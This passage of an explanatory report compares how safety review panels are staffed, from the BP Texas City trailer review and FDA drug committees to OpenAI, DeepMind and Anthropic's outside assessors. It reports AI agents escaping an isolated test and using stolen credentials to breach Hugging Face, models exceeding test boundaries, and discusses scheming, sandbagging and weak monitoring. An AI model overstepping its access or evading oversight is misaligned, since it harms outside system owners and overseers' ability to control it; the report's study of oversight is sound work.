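However, the further analysis would have understated the danger. The workbook predicted that a blast of about 2.5 pounds per square inch (psi) would kill 10% of the people in a wooden building, while an industry guideline predicted the same death rate at 1 psi. The blast at the two closest trailers reached between 2.5 and 2.8 psi. Of the 22 people in the double trailer, 12 died and the other 10 were seriously injured.

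A siting specialist would also have relied on other people's lists of hazards near the trailer, which did not include the one that killed its occupants. The teams that carried out HAZOP studies of the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003 all missed the possibility that the tower could overfill and send liquid into the drum. According to BP, no earlier study of the site had considered a large release from the stack.

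An instrument technician could have told the 2003 HAZOP team how far to trust the tower's level instruments, but the federal rule does not require one to attend. The 1993 study counted those instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a separate safety review cited them as a reason to treat overfilling as not credible. Technicians told the board's investigators that the unit's instruments were run-down. Operators had been unable to read the tower's glass level gauge for years because of dirt on the inside. The data sheet for calibrating the level transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid.

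The refinery had already received some of the missing knowledge in September 2004, the month of the trailer review, when another BP refinery emailed its process safety manager about the workbook's limitations for trailers. The refinery dismissed the concern because its checklist called for a distance of 350 feet, where the risk of death was extremely low. But for a closer trailer the checklist required only further analysis, and the people who had to do it didn't know how.

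The contractors could have contributed too, though they probably knew little about the drum. They held a weekly meeting in the double trailer, so it contained 22 people that day instead of 13. They were also the people at risk, and might have accepted a longer walk to work to be farther from the hazard.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's standards body, afterward wrote a new standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. A ban protects people even when nobody on the review team can use a workbook, although someone still has to decide where the hazardous area ends. The board also asked OSHA to require reviews of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts that could affect safety, but OSHA had not done so by March 2025.

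Texas City is only one accident. Testing whether membership changes decisions takes many meetings with different members.

### Who sits on a drug committee

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, asks outside committees for advice on some applications. A committee reviews the evidence on a drug and votes on questions such as whether the FDA should approve it. The company applying for approval is called the sponsor.

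Most voting members are scientific experts, such as clinicians and biomedical researchers. The law also requires the committee to include a consumer representative, who provides the general public's perspective. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives, who speak for patients with the condition or their caregivers. Both kinds of representative can vote. An industry representative joins the discussion but cannot vote.

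Patients therefore have more formal power over a drug's review than passengers have over a change to air traffic control. They may also have more to contribute, because they know what the disease is like and how much risk they would accept for relief. But the FDA makes the final decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA followed its committees in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA favored approval more often than its advisers did. It also consulted committees less often over that period.

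*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, gives the sample as 409 meetings. Daval and colleagues did not measure how patient and other nonexpert members affected the recommendations, so their results concern the influence of whole committees. They also note that question wording varied a lot and could have affected the votes.

### Whether members with financial ties vote differently

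Drug companies hire leading specialists as consultants and researchers, so the FDA often wants advice from people whom the industry has paid. It can grant a waiver that lets them take part. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006), the FDA granted waivers at the time either because the financial interest was so small that it was unlikely to affect the member's integrity, or because the FDA's need for the member's services outweighed the conflict.

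*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006), by Peter Lurie and colleagues, covers 221 meetings of 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004, based on agendas and transcripts. Lurie was then working at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that often criticizes the drug industry. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict. Of all members and voting consultants, 28% disclosed one, but only 1% of members stepped aside.

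At meetings about specific products, the researchers found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict of interest and votes in favor of the drug. When they recounted the votes without anyone who had a conflict, the margin became less favorable to the drug in most meetings, but the majority decision never changed.

Lurie and colleagues found no meeting at which excluding committee members with industry ties would have reversed the result, though such a reversal is possible when the vote is close. If a committee votes nine to three for a drug and three of the nine have ties to industry, the committee would still favor the drug six to three without them. If the vote is seven to five and three of the seven have ties, excluding them would turn the result into a five-to-four vote against the drug.

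The recount also assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way without the conflicted members. A respected specialist may persuade colleagues before the vote, and excluding the specialist's vote afterwards doesn't remove that influence. The FDA would also have filled the empty seat, possibly with someone who knew less about the disease. The result therefore shows that conflicted votes did not change the outcomes of those meetings, but it does not establish how a committee without conflicted members would have argued.

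In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied a larger sample, of nearly 1,400 members who voted on drug questions between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting in the sponsor's favor were about one and a half times as high for members with ties only to the sponsor as for members without ties, and about five times as high for those who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no such bias.

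If half of the committee members without ties would vote for a drug, these odds mean that 60% of those tied only to the sponsor and 83% of those on the sponsor's advisory boards would do so. The difference may partly explain why Lurie's group found only a weak relationship, since a specialist who works for every company in the field also has a tie to the sponsor.

Neither study can establish that the money changed anyone's mind, because a company may choose advisers who already like its drug. A committee with several of the sponsor's advisers will probably lean toward approval whether the payment or the opinion came first. The order therefore matters less for choosing members than for choosing a remedy, since disclosing a payment will not change an opinion the member already held.

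### Patient groups and drug-company money

The two voting studies concerned direct financial ties, which are rare among patient and consumer representatives. Many of these representatives instead belong to advocacy groups that take money from drug companies. Kanter (who previously published as Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz counted those ties in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026), which covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. They took names from rosters and transcripts, searched online for each person's active roles in advocacy groups, and checked which drug companies had donated to those groups in the same year.

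At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group with drug-company funding. At 11%, the sponsor of the drug under review funded the group. Both percentages are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they could not identify any. Representatives often did not disclose their links to the sponsor-funded groups at the meeting.

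Only 39 consumer representatives covered 224 meetings, an average of nearly six each. Frequent attendance may help a nonscientist follow the evidence, but it narrows the range of public views the FDA hears.

Ethics law does not require a member to step aside for having an active role in a group funded by the sponsor. The FDA treats such a role as an "appearance issue" and may let the member take part under a separate kind of waiver. It has issued these waivers at 27% of meetings and has never published them. The relevant part of its disclosure form, under the heading "Other Involvements", makes up about 2% of the form, and the instructions do not explicitly mention ties to organizations.

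Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes. They point out that at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, so one representative could decide a close vote. The ties may leave a committee with fewer independent views than you would expect from its list of members, but they don't make patients' testimony worthless, since a company may fund a group simply because its members have the disease the company treats.

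### Two hospital teams and one process

Voting studies examine how members judge evidence that others have prepared, but a hazard panel also has to identify the hazards itself. Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber studied this task in *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009). Failure mode and effects analysis, one of the methods that OSHA accepts, is also common in hospitals. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores and uses the result to decide which failures to address first.

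In one study, two multidisciplinary teams separately looked for possible failures in the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can harm patients at the wrong dose. Only about 17% of the failures appeared on both teams' lists. The teams also scored failures differently and would have set different priorities.

This study is the closest of these to an ordinary hazard review, because hospital staff analyzed a real process. It shows that a single team's list can be far from complete even when the team has the right mix of professions. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because comparing two teams cannot separate the effect of their members from differences in how the discussion went or how finely each team divided up the process. The same team might also have produced a different list a month later. A better test would give the same process to many teams, some with a particular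 kind of member and some without.

A hospital could still use the result by having two small teams work separately and then combining their lists. Together they might find more hazards than a single large team would. This would take twice the staff time, and someone would have to reconcile the two teams' scores.

### When members do not share what they know

Psychologists have run experiments that control what each group member knows. Suppose three people must choose between two sites for a trailer. The far site has four drawbacks, and all three people know all of them. The near site has six, but each person knows a different two. Each person alone would choose the near site, because they know of only two drawbacks there and four at the far site. If they pooled everything they knew, they would choose the far site. Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile.

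Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was the best choice given all the information. When every member had all of it, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of groups did, although their members together still had all the information.

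In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also talked more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one person knew, by about two standard deviations, which is a very large difference by the standards of psychology. Groups that brought out more of their members' unique information made better decisions.

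These experiments offer the strongest evidence of cause, because the researchers decided who knew what. But the task makes the effect more likely, because the researchers design a problem in which the shared facts point to the wrong answer, and real panels may seldom face one like it. The participants are also mostly students with little at stake, and the others cannot infer from their professions what they are likely to know. In a later experiment, Stasser and Dennis Stewart told groups which member was the expert on which candidate, and the groups then discussed more of the information that only one person held. A facilitator can do something similar by introducing the instrument technician as the person who knows about the alarms.

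The hidden-profile experiments help explain how people can attend a meeting and add little to it, as Columbia's safety staff did, though those staff may have had nothing unique to report. The experiments are less relevant to the trailer review at Texas City, because in each experimental group the members together have all the facts they need. At Texas City, the process safety manager had received the warning about the workbook, while the review team did not know how to use it.

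## OpenAI: an internal advisory group, a board committee and outside assessors

Federal law requires a chemical plant's hazard team to include someone who knows the process, and a drug committee to include a consumer representative. But OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, chooses who reviews its models before release. Its employees test each major new model, an internal group studies the results and gives advice, and chief executive Sam Altman or his designee makes the decision. The board can overrule that decision, and one of its committees oversees the process. In November 2026, OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organizations examine parts of its safety work from inside the company.

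### From test results to a release decision

The procedure comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for preventing severe harm from its models. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules, so some details below may have changed.

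OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems without much human help. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A High model could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open a new route to severe harm, and it also needs adequate safeguards during development.

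Employees first test whether the model has reached a threshold and write up the results. If it has, they describe the planned safeguards, and the evidence that these will work, in a second report. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of safety leaders from across the company, reads both reports, judges the residual risk and makes a recommendation. Altman or his designate can accept or reject the recommendation and is responsible for accepting the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

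If tests showed that a model could break into well-defended networks, and the advisory group recommended giving it only to vetted security firms, Altman could still release it to everyone. The committee might object, but its members don't run the tests, so they would depend on someone telling them how strongly the advisory group disagreed. In 1986, the NASA officials who accepted the risk of launching Challenger never heard that the booster engineers had objected.

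Company leaders appoint the advisory group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms, and the chair has the final say within the group. OpenAI does not name the members in the framework or reserve seats for particular kinds of expertise. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but does not have to. Its members probably know the models well, and some may be responsible for safeguards. But no seats are reserved for people whom a model's failure could hurt, and all members depend on the leaders they advise for their positions.

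The head of preparedness is in charge of the framework. OpenAI set up a preparedness team in 2023 and moved its head, Aleksander Madry, to other work less than a year later. In December 2025 the company was advertising the job again, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αναζητά νέο Επικεφαλής Ετοιμότητας*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of unfinished models in addition to its own, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside groups tested how long the model could work alone, whether it deceived its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computers. OpenAI reports in its entry for OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that such results inform its model reviews and that it publishes them "where possible and relevant". The outside testers therefore contribute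 evidence, much like the non-voting experts on an FAA panel.

### From nine insiders to a board committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after two leaders of its long-term safety research resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, had complained publicly that the company was putting new products ahead of safety. The committee had ninety days to review OpenAI's safety processes and advise the full board.

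Critics pointed out that all nine members were insiders. Six worked at the company: Altman, Madry, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of safety systems, alignment science and security. The other three, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, were directors who did not work there but already shared responsibility for how it was run. The nine knew OpenAI's models well, but most were reviewing procedures they ran themselves, and Altman was reviewing the limits on his own decisions.

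In September 2024 the board removed Altman and the employees from the committee and made it an independent oversight body. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined. The committee gained the power to delay a release until the company met its safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports.

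When OpenAI reorganized its business in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the commercial company. Kolter sits on the foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but may observe its meetings. In November 2025 the committee still had four members, with Kolter as chair, and it could halt a release. In an interview that month, he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

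The change gave OpenAI reviewers who don't have a product to ship. It also removed the reviewers who worked on the models every day, so the four-person committee now relies on briefings from the managers it oversees when deciding whether to stop a release.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A large group of them escaped and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were looking for information needed for a task, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

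Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face therefore probably had no part in planning the test, because if it had, it would have had good reason to call OpenAI as soon as it noticed intruders.

OpenAI would have seen little reason to invite Hugging Face anyway, since its planners expected the agents to stay inside the test environment. That assumption put other companies' servers outside the analysis, much as the tug drivers were at the imagined airport. Someone needed to challenge it, for example by asking which outside systems the agents would most likely reach if the isolation failed, and who at the companies running them would answer the phone at night.

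OpenAI can't invite every company that runs a server to every test, but it could give one person the job of arguing for the owners of outside systems, and agree on emergency contacts with the few companies most likely to be affected. These steps probably would not have prevented the July breach, because the main failure was in the isolation, which OpenAI's own security staff understood better than any outsider. But a prepared owner could have connected the intrusion to OpenAI sooner.

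The breach also showed that tests can do harm before the advisory group has seen their results. Under the April 2025 framework, the group's main recommendation is about release, and it relies on those tests for evidence. Tests run by outsiders carry a similar danger. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of their tests. The company sometimes lowers a model's safeguards for such tests to measure what the model can do, so an outside tester needs its own hazard review.

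Outsiders did help to investigate the breach afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two staff members, and a researcher from another nonprofit joined them. They had two days on site at first and six in total after two further invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had enough access to establish the scale of the breach, but too much material to check it all themselves in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

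### Late notice to the owners of affected systems

The owner of a system who had no part in planning a test still needs to hear quickly when something goes wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported that month. The agencies may have heard privately before the public did. If not, they lost weeks in which they could have checked their records for signs of intrusion, changed passwords and warned the people whose data they held.

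ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the breach of Hugging Face was also followed by a series of admissions about other incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The FAA sends the findings afterwards to stakeholders who were absent. That would be too slow for a website's owner, who would need something like a promise from the tester to call within hours. Such a promise would be a small burden for OpenAI, although a company that fears a lawsuit may want its lawyers to check the facts before anyone calls.

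### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The concern therefore came from inside the company, which is evidence that OpenAI's own testing can stop a product. It is less clear who made the decision. Under the framework, the advisory group would normally make a recommendation and Altman or his designate would decide, with the board committee able to step in. An outsider could not tell whether Altman accepted the group's advice, rejected a recommendation to release, or acted because the committee was about to step in.

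This is also a weak test of the arrangement, because OpenAI had faced two months of public criticism over its agents and its leaders had strong reasons to be cautious whoever was advising them. A better test would be a decision about a similarly flawed model when a competitor was about to release a rival product. To learn from either case, an outsider would need a record of the recommendation, any dissent and the decision, much like the document an FAA panel produces.

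### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he took this as an accusation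 of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter covered, but did not explain it. They said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and does not fire anyone for raising concerns.

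Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute without the evidence from its investigation. A company has to protect some secrets even from friendly reviewers, and an employee can be right about safety and still break a rule about sharing documents. But whichever side is right, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an outside reviewer are safe, and the careful ones will say less.

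After losing their access to OpenAI, the researchers sent their letter to the board, an advisory council, and the two bodies responsible for reviewing the company's models, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety monitors. OpenAI replied that it was about to complete the contracts.

### Four outside assessors

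Altman had made that promise in September, after Anthropic, a rival AI company, pledged to take in independent evaluators. He said outsiders would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under a White House accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced terms |
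|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Free to set its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
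| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehavior | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results its developer wants. The model may learn to earn the reward in a way the developer did not intend, so METR's assessment could reveal problems that appear before anyone considers a release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes plans to look for signs that training encourages models to work against their controls, and to check whether models do this when OpenAI's staff use them internally.

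Depending on the task, OpenAI offers the assessors material that outside testers usually do not see, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Transluce, for example, can read the raw reasoning that some models write before they answer, and will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce nevertheless says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

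METR's task is also narrower than the one it proposed in October, which was a broad search for misbehavior, ideally with about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work would have. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". A thorough study of one training run could still miss a problem in another, so the results will be weak evidence about OpenAI's models as a whole.

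OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will handle valuable secrets, but they could also let a company keep out a critic. Transluce is not taking payment for the pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and desk space.

Goodfire's position is less clear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may have refused because it values its independence. But OpenAI might still buy it one day, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

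### Talking to staff and publishing the results

An assessor who wants to know why a test went wrong will often need to ask the person who ran it. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

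Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. She said that employees help outsiders "find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors can read employees' internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can obtain official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

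The reply answers part of the criticism. But an assessor can't ask to speak to someone without knowing either who they are or what they know, and this is the kind of person Von Arx is worried about. Access to Slack would make such people easier to find, but it would also expose private remarks and secrets unrelated to safety. OpenAI could let assessors search only the channels where staff discuss tests and incidents, which would address much of the objection while exposing less of this material.

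What Apollo can publish also depends on OpenAI's cooperation. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, if an engineer told Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for two days, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

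Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the public may know least about these models. But it will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can take disputes to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. The committee will therefore get some of its information from people who do not report to Altman, which may matter more for OpenAI's release decisions than the public report does.

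Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI controls so much of what the investigators can see. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors have published support much of the magazine's description. Balesni has also criticized the arrangement, saying that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

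As announced, the assessors will examine evidence and report on it, so they are closer to peer reviewers of a hazard analysis than to panel members. Thezvi observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could find that a test was excellent without learning whether anyone considered its result. Transluce and OpenAI plan to begin a longer assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions about releasing a model.

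## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: outside reviewers of AI safety claims

The assessors at OpenAI mostly examine tests and training runs. Other outside reviewers start with a developer's written argument that its model is safe and look for places where the argument fails. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published such an argument, and six people with almost no inside access spent three months examining it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let reviewers read private versions of its arguments, but it can limit how much of what they learn becomes public.

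### DeepMind's argument about Gemini

DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model addressed the danger of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works toward goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had such goals. It did not try to prove that the model had none, which would have been harder.

According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth that matches the most skilled humans, because ordinary supervision has historically stopped less skilled people from sabotaging the company. The other is situational awareness, such as knowing who is watching it and how. DeepMind gave the model tasks that required these abilities and concluded from the results that it was not capable enough. The argument works if the model lacks either ability.

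### Six reviewers and a published paper

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is the six reviewers' own account of the review. Between them, they knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it, and together they did roughly four months' work for one person.

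The reviewers relied on public documents: the safety case, DeepMind's general policy on dangerous capabilities, and the model card, a short description of the model. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The group then brainstormed ways the model could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. Two members each took one branch of the argument, checked every step, and criticized each other's work. Others looked for counterexamples and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.

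Some of the problems the reviewers found were missing definitions. DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than a billion dollars in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It had also said the case applied to "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The scope matters because a model that can change software on billions of phones has far more ways to do damage than one that helps a few researchers write code.

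The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, but the losses from the CrowdStrike crash easily exceed it. Both were accidents, and nobody hid anything. They show that ordinary checks can let a disastrous change through, which weakens DeepMind's comparison with supervised employees, although they don't show that a saboteur could get a harmful change approved on purpose.

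Barrett and colleagues thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers also pointed out that AI systems can produce more work than people can realistically check, and that tired or trusting supervisors miss things.

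### What the reviewers could not check

The reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had a private list of hazards, a fuller description of the system or an estimate of the residual risk. They also could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a release. If DeepMind wrote the safety case only as research, some of their criticism is too harsh, because they held it to the standard for a deployment decision.

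The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, a technique they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter people's bias toward their own arguments. The technique is good for finding objections, but it does not produce a balanced verdict. The review appeared about eleven months after the safety case, too late to affect the original decision.

The team's expertise helps explain its findings. People who had worked on safety assurance knew which documents to expect and noticed that they were missing. No member is identified as having supervised AI systems inside Google. An engineer who approves changes to Google Search could have told the team how often a bad change gets through, which would have been more useful than knowing about two accidents at other companies.

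### Choosing a review team

Barrett and colleagues recommend that the most experienced member lead the review team, ideally someone who has already used the chosen method for safety cases. The claims under review should determine the other members, who might include safety engineers from other industries, people who have modelled AI risks, and people who have built and run AI tests. A new team can begin with a workshop led by an outside expert and with practice on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, so that it can compare results.

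The review team also advises members to read the safety case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. In the team's own review, members identified many of the concerns it later developed during their separate first readings, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of them. When the team returned to these early notes at the end, it found several important points it had never followed up, including that a model may not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

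Reviewers should also judge the hazards, the residual risk and the weakest parts of the argument before they read the developer's own analysis of them. This takes longer, but reviewers who start with the developer's list of hazards will probably spend most of their time on those hazards.

This advice rests on one team's experience with one document, and no second team read the same case together for comparison. But the advice is consistent with the hidden-profile experiments, in which groups spent too much time discussing what everyone already knew. Writing notes in private at least gets each member's doubts on paper before the discussion starts.

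### The proposal for an opposing team

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who were among the first to describe how safety cases might work for advanced AI, suggested pairing each safety case with a "risk case". A separate team would argue that releasing the model was too dangerous, and the decision-maker would hear both sides, as in a trial.

No AI developer appears to have published an opposing team's case alongside its own before a release. The closest published attempt is probably the three "counter-cases" in Barrett and colleagues' review. They argue that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests, trusted human oversight too much, and examined the model without examining the organization that built and supervised it. But the same people argued against the safety case and reviewed it, and nobody was waiting for their answer before releasing a model.

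An opposing team would make it harder for managers to say they had never heard an objection. However, a team whose job is to object will find something wrong with every model, and managers may learn to ignore it. The team would also need to know what standard of proof applies. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger and lost, partly because managers expected them to prove that the booster would fail.

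### Anthropic's early reviewers

Anthropic makes its own release decisions, and outside reviewers can criticize the evidence but have no vote. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether to deploy a model and informed the board. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The responsible scaling officer is now Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

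METR, the nonprofit that also works with OpenAI, has done much of this review work. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging the company's work. METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy.

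METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI systems doing AI research. The worry is that such systems could improve AI faster than people can keep it safe. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence.

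All these reviews covered reports Anthropic had already written. A reviewer who tests a model before release has a better chance of influencing the decision but usually has much less time. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR did not check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies or whether it behaved as Anthropic intended.

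### The September pledge

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Days later, the company named its first partner, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The two had not yet settled the terms.

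A month later it admitted six METR employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators:

| Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
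| Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the level above | METR |

The six evaluators have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French report on the announcement, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. This could help METR learn about problems it would not have known to ask about.

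SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had published a pilot review of the same subject in the previous report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. It was also in talks with Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

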